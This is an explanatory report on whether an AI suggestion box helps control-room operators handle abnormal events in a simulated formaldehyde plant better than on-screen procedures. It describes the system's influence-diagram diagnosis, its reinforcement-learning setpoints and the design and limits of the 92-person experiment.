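# Do AI suggestions help control-room operators handle abnormal plant events better than on-screen procedures?

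## What does an operator do in an abnormal event, and what kinds of help are being compared?

Chemical works, oil refineries and power stations run continuously, each controlled by a few operators in a control room. Screens show the plant's temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and operators can open a valve or slow a pump with a click. Automatic controllers make most of the routine adjustments. Operators matter most in an abnormal event, which is a fault or disturbance that takes the process outside its normal range and needs operator action. They then usually work from written procedures. *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) defines these, for nuclear plants, as instructions that guide operators in monitoring, decision making and control.

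Some plants keep these procedures on paper and others show them on a screen. A few experimental control rooms add a suggestion box, an area of the screen where an AI names the fault, predicts its consequence and recommends actions, sometimes with an exact control setting. The formaldehyde plant experiment is the most direct test of whether the box helps operators more than on-screen procedures alone. In it, 92 people ran a simulated chemical plant for a research project called Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC).

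### One event, from alarm to recovery

The simulated plant begins with a storage tank of liquid methanol. A pump draws methanol out to feed the process, and nitrogen flows in above the liquid to keep the pressure up. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure falls. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) ranks the possible outcomes from least to most severe: safe, air entering the tank, a shutdown, and implosion, in which the tank collapses inwards.

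Before any of this, the operator monitors the screens for anything unusual. An attentive operator may see the pressure falling and correct it before any alarm sounds, but more often the alarm comes first. When the pressure reaches a preset low limit, the control system sounds a tone and adds PAL01, the tag for low pressure in the tank section, to the alarm list. A second tank alarm, FAL01, may also be on the list, in which case the operator has to decide which to look at first.

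The operator next has to diagnose why the pressure is low. This is harder than it looks, because the PAL01 alarm doesn't indicate the cause, and different causes need different actions. If the automatic pressure control has failed, the operator switches the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and sets the flow by hand. If the main nitrogen source has failed, the operator has to change over to a backup supply, which starts slowly, and adjust the pump's power in the meantime to hold the pressure.

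Finally, the operator needs to check the result of the action. Is the pressure rising? Has the alarm cleared? Has the correction upset something further along, such as the reactor's methanol supply after a change in pump power? An operator who skips this check can fail to notice that the diagnosis was wrong and the tank is still emptying. Other accounts divide the sequence differently (the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, lists monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation), but they describe much the same work.

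### Alarms, alarm floods and mimics

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) defines an alarm as a signal to an operator of a problem that requires attention and a response. Large plants need alarms because they have too many parameters and components for people to watch individually, as *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) explains for a particle accelerator.

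*OperAItor* (2026), which describes a simulated chemical plant controlled by language-model agents, defines a high alarm by a threshold *L* and a margin *h*. The alarm switches on when the measured value reaches *L* or more, and clears only when the value drops below *L* − *h*. The margin keeps the alarm from flickering on and off while the value hovers at the limit. For a low alarm such as PAL01, the inequalities are reversed. Designers set the threshold so that the alarm comes before automatic protection starts, so a worsening event may produce first an alarm, then a protective interlock, then a plant stop. Acknowledging the alarm records that somebody has seen it but does not change the process, so the tank keeps losing pressure.

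An alarm only gives the operator time to act, so the operator's response is the important part. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among its principles that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse.

Alarm priorities are meant to show operators which alarm to handle first. In the formaldehyde simulator, yellow marks low priority, orange medium and red high; without prioritisation, every alarm stays white. The scheme works only if few alarms are high priority. The Energy Institute reproduces a recommendation from EEMUA, a British engineering users' association, that 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. It also gives the actual split for oil and gas, petrochemicals and power, which is 25%, 40% and 35% in each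 industry. With that many high-priority alarms, the labels no longer help operators choose where to start.

Even good priorities may not be enough in an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short time than an operator can deal with individually. The safety consultancy exida gives ten or more alarms in ten minutes as an example. ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, says an operator can manage a sustained average of at most about 12 an hour, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees. Rates in real floods can be far higher. The Energy Institute reports 8,500 alarms during one incident, about 12 every minute, at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Many of the alarms in a flood are repeats or consequences of one fault, and ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* explains that operators can no longer pick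 out the important ones.

To find the cause of an alarm, the operator opens a mimic, a schematic screen of one plant section showing its vessels, pipes and valves. For the falling tank pressure, the operator would open the tank mimic. The formaldehyde simulator has three screens. The middle one gives an overview of the plant, the left one shows the open mimic, and the right one shows the alarm list and the written or AI help. Two accidents in 2005 showed that how much a mimic helps depends on what its designer put on it.

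### Texas City and Buncefield

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower while none flowed out. The tower overfilled, liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2007 final report found that the level indicator had shown the level falling while it was rising. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the reading corresponded to 2.4 metres of liquid when the true level was 48 metres. A separate high-level alarm never went off. The control system displayed the flows into and out of the unit on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them.

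The written procedure did not direct the operator to compare the two flows either. Managers had let it go out of date while certifying it every year as current, so the crew had learned to treat it as rough guidance. The operator also had very little spare time, since by BP's own assessment the routine running of the three units on that operator's board took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, even without a startup. The Board cites earlier research in which operators' workload more than doubled during upsets.

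The Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded in December of the same year, injuring more than 40 people. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, which consists of the two British regulators responsible for major hazards. A tank was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on its reading, so none could sound, and the supervisors habitually relied on alarms to control the filling. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and this tank's window was at or near the back of the stack. The written procedures that existed were "short on detail", with no guidance on which tank to fill or when it was acceptable to fill one past its high-level alarm.

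Investigators found that overlapping windows at Buncefield hid the tank's display and that the alarms never activated. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, cite the accident slightly inaccurately as a case in which overlapping mimics hid critical alarms. The difference matters for any help that starts from an alarm, because operators have no reason to look up the procedure for an alarm that has not sounded. An AI that relied on the same stuck gauge would have been wrong too. One that compared the level with the incoming flow might have caught the fault, but so might a much simpler system. The Competent Authority points out that later versions of the depot's own gauging system could raise an alarm when the two did not match. No screen would have fixed the maintenance, staffing and management problems that also contributed to both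 accidents.

### Paper, panel and suggestion box

Amazu and colleagues built three forms of help for the formaldehyde simulator. The oldest is a paper booklet, with contents listed by alarm number and yellow tabs marking the plant sections. The procedure panel puts similar instructions on the right-hand screen. The operator clicks on a plant section, such as Tank, then on an alarm tag, such as PAL01, and the steps appear alongside. For PAL01, the first two steps are troubleshooting, the next two are control actions and the last two evaluate the result, so the steps follow the operator's own sequence quite closely. The suggestion box is on the same screen and gives advice on the event in progress.

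| Step | Paper booklet | Procedure panel | Suggestion box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the instructions | Operator searches the pages | Operator clicks section, then alarm | Advice appears on the screen |
| Work out the cause | Operator, using the troubleshooting steps | Operator, using the troubleshooting steps | AI names a fault; operator judges whether it fits |
| Decide what to do | Operator applies general steps to this event | Operator applies general steps to this event | AI recommends actions; operator accepts or rejects them |
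| Act on the plant | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Check the result | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Moving procedures from paper to a screen mostly changes how the operator searches for information. With AI suggestions, the system makes the first attempt at diagnosis and the operator reviews it. The operator still works the controls and can ignore the advice.

People who had the AI suggestion box also had the procedure panel, and could use either or both. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding AI advice to on-screen procedures, but not whether AI advice could replace them.

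### Situation awareness, workload and task load

The box might speed up recovery, but researchers also measure the operator's situation awareness and workload, which are easy to confuse. Situation awareness means perceiving what the plant is doing, understanding why, and anticipating what it will do next. Amazu and colleagues take these three levels from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. In the tank event, an operator with good situation awareness has noticed the low pressure, knows that the nitrogen has stopped, and can predict that the pressure will keep dropping for as long as the pump runs. Workload is the effort and strain the operator experiences in meeting the event's demands.

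Those demands are the task load. The experimenter sets them by choosing the scenario, which determines the number of alarms, the complexity of the fault and the time available. Despite its name, the NASA Task Load Index is the standard questionnaire for workload, as the term is used here, because people use it to rate how demanding they found the task.

The three can change independently. If two operators face the same nitrogen failure, their task load is identical. One reads the procedure, opens the tank mimic, compares pressure with nitrogen flow and works out that the automatic control has failed. This is hard work, but at the end she can explain what happened and what to watch for. The other copies a recommended valve setting from the suggestion box. The pressure recovers just as well with little effort, but he may be unable to say why. His workload and situation awareness are both lower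 than hers, and a test that recorded only the recovery would give them the same score. A clear statement of the fault, however, might spare an operator ten minutes of confusion and leave him both less strained and better informed.

### Two expectations

The argument for AI suggestions is that they could relieve overload. In a serious event, an operator may face hundreds of alarms and readings at once, and Amazu and colleagues argue that a mathematical model can process that much information when a person cannot. If the model identifies the fault immediately, the operator spends less time searching through alarms, mimic displays and procedure steps, and has more time left before the tank or reactor reaches its limit. Suggesting an exact valve setting should also reduce adjustment errors. By this argument, suggestions should help most in an alarm flood, when searching takes longest.

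The case against AI suggestions is older than current AI. Operators who mostly watch automation lose track of what the process is doing, and then have to take over when the automation fails. *Managing the unexpected* describes this as a growing problem in highly automated plants. AI suggestions could extend the problem from control to diagnosis, with operators waiting to be told what is wrong. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) reviews evidence that reliable automation makes busy operators complacent, while repeated false alarms teach them to distrust the system and stop using it. The paper is about computer security, so the comparison is loose, but both complacency and distrust would do harm in a control room.

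The box could also be one more thing for operators to read. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, recall that computer-based alarm systems were introduced to solve operators' difficulties but apparently added to them, by making the system more complex, supplying even more information and placing more emphasis on monitoring.

Much of the disagreement is about how operators check the AI's suggestions. An operator who verifies every suggestion against the mimic display and the procedure may save no time. Skipping these checks saves a good deal of time but exposes the operator to automation bias, in which people accept the system's errors. The case for AI suggestions therefore depends on operators being able to check the advice faster than they could have worked it out themselves.

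## How does the suggestion box work out what to recommend?

The suggestion box in the formaldehyde plant experiment combines a dynamic influence diagram with reinforcement-learning agents, and does not use a language model (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*). The diagram is a probability model, repeated over time, that includes the operator's possible decisions and how bad each outcome would be. The team wrote it by hand from the plant's physics. The agents are neural networks trained by trial and error on the simulator. The diagram identifies the fault and picks a range for the control setting, and an agent then proposes an exact number.

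### Finding the fault

An influence diagram is a network of nodes with arrows between them. Some nodes stand for measured values such as pressure. Others stand for possible faults, decisions the operator can make, consequences such as an implosion, and what each consequence would cost. An arrow means that one node affects another. Each uncertain node has a table that gives the probability of each of its possible values, for every combination of values in the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

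To find a fault, the model looks for readings that don't fit together. While the tank's nitrogen valve is in automatic mode and nothing is wrong, the flow stays at about 3.9 to 4 m³/h. A much lower flow with automatic mode still on is a very unlikely combination. The model measures the misfit with a conflict score:

conf(e₁, …, eₙ) = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

Each *e* is one reading. The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing all the readings together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the model's probability for that combination. A score above zero means the combination is less likely under the model than it would be if the readings were unrelated, and the system flags an anomaly.

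As an invented example, suppose automatic mode is on 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time. Low flow nearly always occurs in manual mode, so automatic mode and low flow coincide only 1% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time. The fraction is 0.09 / 0.01, or 9, and its logarithm is positive, so there is a conflict. The model then adds a possible fault to the readings and recalculates. Suppose the automatic control has a 1% probability of failing, and the model calculates a 0.8% probability that this failure, automatic mode and low flow all occur together. The fraction becomes (0.09 × 0.01) / 0.008, or about 0.11. Its logarithm is negative, which means the fault accounts for the readings. The model can only try faults that its designers have listed.

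### Looking ahead and choosing an action

With a fault identified, the model works forward through ten steps of one minute each. Every step is a copy of the same network, and the pressure predicted in one step feeds into the next. The prediction relies on the ideal gas law, which for this tank is

P = (8,314 × 298 × M) / (28 × V)

where *P* is the pressure in pascals, *M* the mass of nitrogen in kilograms, *V* the volume of the gas space in cubic metres, 298 the temperature in kelvin and 28 the molecular mass of nitrogen. If the nitrogen stops, *M* stays the same while the pump draws out methanol and enlarges *V*, so the pressure falls. The model treats 101,200 to 102,600 pascals as safe and anything below 96,800 as certain to end in an accident. On those figures, the gas space has to grow by only about 5% to take the tank from one to the other.

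The model compares the available actions by their expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here *a* is an action, such as setting the nitrogen flow to a certain level, and *h* is a possible outcome, such as the tank imploding. *U*(*a*, *h*) is the utility of taking action *a* when the outcome is *h*, which in this system is mostly a cost with a minus sign. *P*(*h* | evidence) is the probability of the outcome given the current readings, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. Although the formula doesn't show it, the evidence also has to include the action under consideration, because the action changes the probabilities. More nitrogen, for example, makes an implosion less likely.

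This example uses three possible flows with invented probabilities. Losing the tank costs $1 million, in line with the figure Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest for an explosion, and keeping it safe costs nothing.

| Nitrogen flow (m³/h) | Tank implodes | Tank stays safe | Tank bursts | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −300 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −20 |
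| 7 to 10 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −150 |

For the middle row, the sum is (−1,000 × 0.01) + (0 × 0.98) + (−1,000 × 0.01) = −20. This is the highest of the three, so the model would recommend 4 to 7. It goes through the other controls in the same way. The box omits any control that is best left at its default, which is one reason the advice is so short.

### From a range to an exact number

The diagram gives a range because it divides pressure, flow and the other quantities into intervals. Its tables need an entry for every combination of intervals. To fill in the pressure table, the developers took 25 sample values from each interval of gas mass and gas volume, used the gas law to calculate the pressure, and counted how often it fell in each pressure interval. Finer intervals would give more precise advice, but could make the model too slow to use. A table linking three quantities has 1,000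 entries if each quantity has 10 intervals and a million if each has 100, and the ten time steps multiply the calculation again.

A reinforcement-learning agent has no such categories, and can output any number. It learns by acting on the simulated plant and receiving a reward after each action:

r = − Σ |yᵢ − yᵢ,target|

Here *yᵢ* is a measured variable, such as tank pressure, and *yᵢ,target* is the value it should have. The reward is zero when every variable is on target and becomes more negative the further the plant drifts, so an agent that maximises its reward learns settings that bring the plant back to target quickly.

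The system has separate agents for the nitrogen flow, the pump power and the reactor's cooling temperature, and the diagram's diagnosis determines which one runs. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, argue that this specialisation makes training more efficient. Their plots show the process returning to normal if an operator follows the trained agents' advice exactly. For the reactor, however, this requires constant and abrupt changes to the cooling temperature, which would be hard for someone entering the numbers by hand during an alarm flood.

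It is hard to tell by inspecting a neural network why it proposed a particular number, so the developers added a range check, which Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023) describe in *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support*. The operator sees the agent's number if it lies inside the diagram's range, and otherwise sees only the range.

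The check would catch an agent's proposal of 12 m³/h when the range was 4 to 7, but 4.1 and 6.9 would both pass. It also wouldn't help if the diagram identified the wrong fault, because the range itself might then be wrong. A stuck sensor, like the gauge at Buncefield, could cause errors in both the diagram's diagnosis and the agents' proposals.

### Two nitrogen failures

In the first and easiest of the three scenarios, the tank's pressure controller stops working 60 seconds into the run. This controller opens and closes the nitrogen valve, so the flow drops while the valve is still in automatic mode. The model detects this conflict and attributes it to a fault labelled "control valve failure". The label is slightly misleading, because the operator can still set the valve by hand. Of the available actions, switching to manual and setting a flow of 4 to 7 m³/h has the highest expected utility.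 This range is above the normal flow, presumably because the tank has to regain lost pressure. The agent proposes 5.6 m³/h, which is within the range, so the box displays 5.6.

The second scenario begins with the same symptom, low flow in automatic mode, but this time the main nitrogen source has failed. The model first wrongly diagnoses a control valve failure, which would cause the same symptom. When it checks again ten seconds later, the flow still doesn't match its set point, so the model changes its diagnosis to a failure of the primary system and recommends the backup supply.

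The backup takes two minutes to come on, and in the model the nitrogen flow during that time is 0 to 1.5 m³/h. To slow the fall in pressure until then, the box recommends reducing the pump's power to an exact setting supplied by the pump agent. Once the pressure is back in its target range, the box recommends returning the pump to automatic.

The system corrected its diagnosis quickly here, but an operator who acted on the first diagnosis immediately could have switched the valve to manual before the advice changed. The system could correct itself only because its list of faults also included failure of the primary supply.

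### What the operator sees

The box sits at the bottom right of the support screen, below the procedure panel. It shows the predicted fault, its possible consequence, a short list of actions and, where the range check allows, an exact setting. The operator does not see the probabilities or utilities. If no anomaly is present, the advice is to keep monitoring the plant.

The operator accepts a suggestion by clicking an acknowledgement button next to the advice, but the click doesn't move any valve. The button is purple while a suggestion is waiting and white once the operator has accepted it, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. It also blinks when the advice changes, as it would after the revised diagnosis in the second scenario. The first version of the box had no such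 button, and some participants became so frustrated that they went back to the on-screen procedures.

*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), which describes the published dataset, explains that the simulator logs each recommendation and whether the operator accepted it. The log is probably an imperfect record of who followed the advice, because participants often forgot to click the button.

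The developers based the box's advice on the panel's written procedures, but kept only the necessary actions. They left out the troubleshooting steps because the diagram has already identified a fault. They also left out the evaluation steps, although the model keeps checking the plant and updating its advice. The shorter advice spares operators some problems with the written procedures, which sometimes sent participants to a second procedure or had them wait without specifying how long. But it also omits the steps in which an operator would have gathered evidence for the diagnosis and checked that the action had worked. Those steps are still in the panel above, but the operator has to decide to read them.

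### Four kinds of help in one box

The suggestion box combines an early warning, a diagnosis, a shortened procedure and an exact setting. Everyone in the suggestion group received all four, so the experiment can't show which made a difference.

The conflict score gives the early warning, because it can reveal a fault before the pressure has fallen far enough to set off PAL01. It is not clear how much participants could use this warning. The original plan for the experiment, in *Analysing "Human-in-the-Loop" for Advances in Process Safety* (Amazu, Briwa and colleagues, 2023), required operators to wait for the first critical alarm before intervening. But the 2024 paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues mentions participants who fixed the fault before any alarm, so the rule can't have been strict in practice. An ordinary mismatch alarm, like the one in later versions of Buncefield's gauging system,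 could also give early warning of a low nitrogen flow.

The diagnosis is harder to replace than the shortened procedure, because the system has to distinguish between faults with the same symptom. Shortening the procedure is mostly editing, since a well-written screen page could list the same few actions once operators know the fault.

The written procedure already gives a range for the setting, as Amazu and colleagues note, and its author could have printed the midpoint. The midpoint wouldn't adapt to the state of the plant as the agent's number does, but it might be good enough. Faster tank recovery in the suggestion group would therefore not be evidence that the reinforcement learning was worth adding. Testing that would require another group whose box showed the range "4 to 7" instead of an exact setting such as "5.6".

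### Limits of a hand-built model

Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the main technical problem is that the approach does not scale easily. Writing the equations for a whole plant takes a long time, so they modelled only selected parts. The tank model covers the first two scenarios. For the third, a cooling fault that threatens to overheat the reactor, they judged a full model of the process infeasible and built a smaller one for that event alone. A simpler model would cover more of the plant, but its advice would be vaguer.

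Some of the model's tables are based on the developers' logic or on assumed probabilities rather than on physics. The 2024 paper lists revising these tables and refining them with plant data as future work. Until then, the accuracy of the expected utilities depends on the developers' estimates.

The list of faults is a more serious restriction, because the model explains a conflict by trying only the faults on that list. An unlisted fault might leave the conflict unexplained, or it might look enough like a listed fault for the box to name the wrong one. For example, a flow sensor that wrongly read low could resemble a failure of the automatic control, at least until the pressure readings contradicted that diagnosis.

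The box also gives operators little help in noticing such a mistake. The model compares several actions, but the box shows only the ones it recommends. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that would show the likely results of following the advice. The diagram could supply the predictions, but they had not built the display.

The procedure panel has instructions for all 80 of the plant's alarms across six sections. The developers designed the suggestion box for three events, and the experiment tested it on the same three.

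## How was the main experiment run, and how was task load varied?

Each participant in the formaldehyde plant experiment faced the same three events in a session of about two hours, half of it training and half at the controls. Ninety-two people volunteered, 36 women and 56 men. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and the others included doctoral students, some professors and a few people from outside the university. They were 21 to 61 years old, with a mean age of 25 and a standard deviation of 5.4 years, so few can have been veteran operators.

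Abbas and colleagues, who compared only the two groups with on-screen procedures, report that both groups rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 out of 5 on average, and their familiarity with control rooms at 2, so neither had an obvious advantage. Amazu and colleagues list participants' low familiarity with control rooms as a limitation. It is hard to say whether this made the AI suggestions look more or less useful. Novices have more to gain from being given a diagnosis. Experienced operators may not need one, but they may also be quicker to notice when it is wrong.

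### A two-hour session

Participants read a two-page information sheet, signed a consent form and answered questions about their background. A five-minute video introduced the screens and the rules. Participants then trained for 30 to 45 minutes on how the process behaves, the operating procedures and the kind of help their group would have. Instructors scored each person from 1 to 5 on practical skills such as changing a value, finding a plant section, acknowledging an alarm and locating a procedure.

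After a short break, participants put on eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. They then did three runs of 15 to 18 minutes each, with questionnaires and a rest of up to ten minutes in between. The first 20 participants have no eye-tracking data.

Participants had only 45 minutes to learn a plant with six sections and 80 possible alarms, some of them deliberate nuisances unrelated to the fault. The suggestion group had to learn an extra tool in the same time. Amazu and colleagues saw participants open the wrong procedure because they had misread an alarm's name, and forget to acknowledge the critical alarm although they had practised doing so. One person hit the emergency shutdown while trying to close a mimic, because both buttons were blue.

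### Four groups

The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups and gave each a different set of equipment.

| Group | Alarm priorities | Procedures | Suggestion box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No | Paper booklet | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | Paper booklet | No |
| Group 3 (procedure group) | Yes | Procedure panel | No |
| Group 4 (suggestion group) | Yes | Procedure panel | Yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single respect, so the researchers compared neighbouring groups. They call the change between Groups 1 and 2 "alarm rationalisation" and expected it to filter out non-critical alarms. However, Amazu and colleagues describe a smaller change, in which the alarms in Group 2 have priority colours and those in Group 1 are all white.

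The relevant comparison for AI suggestions is between the procedure group and the suggestion group, because their equipment differs only by the box. Comparing Group 4 with Group 1 might show a bigger difference, but that difference would also include any effect of the coloured alarms and the on-screen procedures.

The suggestion group kept the procedure panel because the team wanted to see which source people relied on when they could use the procedures, the suggestions or both. Keeping the panel also made practical sense because the suggestions cover only three events. Without it, participants would have had nothing to consult about most of the alarms in a flood.

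Participants didn't have to follow the suggestions, so the comparison measures the effect of offering advice, which may be quite different from the effect of following it. Drug trials have the same problem when patients don't take their pills. Amazu and colleagues observed that many participants in the suggestion group preferred the panel. Some who tried to follow both sources thought they conflicted and stopped using the box. If suggestions help the people who use them, the group average will understate the benefit.

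Amazu and colleagues say that they randomised participants by time of day, which should keep one group from doing all its runs late in the afternoon. They do not make clear whether they also chose at random who got the suggestion box.

### Labels and sample sizes

Several papers analyse these volunteers, but they don't all label the groups the same way. In most of them, G1 is the group with paper procedures and white alarms. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses G1 for participants with on-screen procedures and no suggestions, and G2 for those with suggestions.

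| Paper | Procedure group | Suggestion group | Total analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazu and colleagues, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* | G3, 21 people | G4, 21 people | 84 in four groups (questionnaires) |
| Amazu and colleagues, *Managing the unexpected* | Group 3, 21 people | Group 4, 21 people | 87 in four groups |
| Abbas and colleagues | GroupN, 23 people | GroupAI, 25 people (23 in a caption) | 47 in two groups |
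| Mietkiewicz and colleagues, *Physiological Impact Assessment* | G1, 20 people | G2, 21 people | 41 in two groups |

Ninety-two people in four equal groups makes 23 per group. For the questionnaires, Amazu and colleagues dropped two people from each group because of missing answers, leaving 21. The same paper also gives 20 per group at one point, which would make only 80 participants and may be left over from an earlier plan.

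The group sizes in Abbas and colleagues are harder to explain, because no combination of the published figures gives 47. Groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48, and 25 is more than an equal split of 92 would allow. The caption's figure of 23 fits the equal split but brings the total to 46.

The physiological paper also lacks complete data for some of its 41 participants. Three runs per participant would give 123 measurements, but the degrees of freedom in the pulse analysis, which depend on the number of measurements, imply only 93. About a quarter of the runs are therefore missing from that analysis.

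One or two people more or fewer would hardly change a large difference between the groups, though they could change whether a borderline result is statistically significant. The overlap between the papers matters more, because when two of them report the same effect, their data come mostly from the same people, so the second result is not a replication of the first.

### Three scenarios

Each run was one scenario, made up of one fault and its consequences. Amazu and colleagues say they set the complexity through the number of alarms and the number of steps in the task.

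| | Failed pressure control | Failed nitrogen supply | Cooling fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in session | First | Second | Third |
| Intended task load | Low | Medium | High |
| Plant section | Tank | Tank | Heat recovery and reactor |
| Alarm flood | No | No | Yes |
| Main task | Set nitrogen flow by hand | Change to backup and adjust pump | Call supervisor and control reactor temperature |
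| Main danger | Tank implodes | Tank implodes | Reactor overheats |
| Can the operator end the event? | Yes | Yes | No |

Both tank scenarios start with a loss of nitrogen flow. The failed-supply scenario takes more work because the operator first has to check whether the valve works and then has to manage the slow-starting backup.

In the cooling fault, a temperature controller fails in the heat recovery section, where heat exchangers cool the gas leaving the reactor. The alarms include FAL11, for low cooling-water flow, and TAH17, for high temperature. The manual control for the cooling water has also failed, so the operator can't make the obvious response of switching to manual and adjusting the flow. The operator should then call the supervisor, who explains that only a field operator out in the plant can repair the fault. Meanwhile, more alarms arrive, and the operator has to keep the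 reactor from overheating by adjusting the temperature of its own cooling system.

In this scenario, the operator can only keep the reactor from overheating until the field operator finishes, so the researchers timed how long participants kept it under control. They counted a reactor temperature of 400 °C or more as overheating and assumed that the field operator would have finished by the 18th minute. A longer time was better here, unlike in the tank scenarios, where they timed how quickly the low-pressure alarm cleared.

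The supervisor also told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest. According to Amazu and colleagues, none of them managed to focus only on that alarm, and some never called the supervisor. Only this scenario involved talking to another person.

The papers differ on one of the goals. In their dataset description, Amazu and colleagues say that participants facing the failed pressure control had to keep a pressure switch, PSL01, from activating within seven minutes of the first alarm. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* and *Managing the unexpected* list the same switch under the cooling fault, with a limit of 18 minutes. Alarm tags ending in 01 generally belong to the tank, so the seven-minute version is probably right.

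### Scenarios and time windows

Abbas and colleagues also use the word "scenario" for the numbered time windows they cut each recording into for the eye-tracking analysis.

"Scenario 1" is the baseline window, from the start of a run to the first critical alarm, when the participant is only watching the plant. "Scenario 2" is the critical-alarm window, from that alarm until it clears or the run ends. All three faults have these two windows. "Scenario 3" is the alarm-overflow window, from the second critical alarm to the end of the run, and it occurs only with the cooling fault.

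Readers will therefore misread the results if they take the researchers' "scenario 2" to mean the failed nitrogen supply. The map of where people looked during "scenario 2" covers the critical-alarm period and is not specific to the nitrogen failure. The researchers use the baseline window to allow for differences between individuals, dividing a measure such as pupil size by its baseline value.

Abbas and colleagues say they designed the scenarios partly to vary task load and observe its effect on performance. For their main comparison of the groups, however, they rescaled the results within each scenario and averaged them into one figure per person. This keeps the hardest scenario from dominating the average, but it also hides how performance varied with load. An advantage for the suggestion group could come equally from all three scenarios or almost entirely from the easy ones.

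### Did the load go up?

The researchers ranked the scenarios in advance by what Amazu and colleagues call "assumed complexity". Participants may not have found them harder in that order, which is worth checking.

Participants failed more often in the cooling scenario than in the tank scenarios, where the pressure control failed. A statistical model in *Managing the unexpected*, by Amazu and colleagues, estimates the probability of success at 0.98 or 0.99 in every group for the tank scenarios and between 0.22 and 0.52 for the cooling scenario. Part of this difference could be because the cooling scenario had a stricter test of success. Participants passed the tank scenarios if the pressure was recovering at the end without a shutdown, but failed the cooling scenario if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm.

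Participants also became less satisfied with the written procedures. On a five-point scale, the procedure group's average rating fell from 4.23 to 4.15 to 3.32, and the suggestion group's from 4.26 to 3.98 to 3.10. Amazu and colleagues think increasing difficulty may explain this, but acknowledge that session length may also have affected the ratings, especially in the last scenario.

The physical measurements are less supportive. Mietkiewicz and colleagues adjusted each person's pulse for its baseline level and obtained these averages:

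| Scenario | Procedure group, beats per minute | Suggestion group, beats per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pressure control | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Failed nitrogen supply | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| Cooling fault | 80.5 | 71.5 |

In the paper's own figures, both groups had their highest pulse in the easiest scenario, which contradicts its conclusion that more complex scenarios raised the pulse. Nerves are the most likely reason for the high pulse in the easiest scenario, since it was everyone's first run.

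Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but pupil size hardly differed between the scenarios. Differences at least this large would occur about 77% of the time if the scenario had no effect (p = 0.768). Skin temperature rose from each run to the next in both groups, by about half a degree in total. This could be due to the load or to wearing a watch for an hour.

The cooling fault was much harder to handle successfully, but there is only weak evidence that it took more mental effort. Operators can fail because they have too much to do or because no action they take will remove the fault, and these are different problems for an AI system to solve.

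In any simulator that responds to its user, the experimenter chooses the fault, but the number of alarms depends partly on how the operator handles it. An operator who restores the nitrogen early may never see the later tank alarms, while one who adjusts the wrong valve creates new ones. If suggestions lead to an earlier repair, the suggestion group has less to do for the rest of the run. That is a real benefit, but it means the two groups no longer face the same load after the first few minutes.

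### What changed along with the load

Everyone did the scenarios in the same order, easiest first. The two groups can still be compared within a scenario, because both had done the same number of runs when they reached it. But the fixed order makes it hard to tell whether the benefit of suggestions depends on load, since participants had also had more practice by the time they reached the harder scenarios.

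Let *B* be the suggestion group's advantage over the procedure group in a given scenario, on some measure that works for all three. The change in that advantage between the easiest and the hardest scenario is then roughly

*B*(cooling fault) − *B*(pressure control) = load + order + plant section + solvability + quality of advice

where each term on the right is the part of the change due to that cause. The experiment supplies one number for the left side, which is not enough to work out five unknowns.

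Scenario order alone has several effects. Participants get better at using the screens with practice, but they get more tired. The suggestion group also gains experience of the AI, so its members have had two chances to decide whether they trust it before they reach the cooling fault. The failed pressure control prepares participants well for the failed nitrogen supply, because both use the tank mimic and the nitrogen controls, although it could mislead them into trying the same repair again. Neither scenario gives much practice with the reactor.

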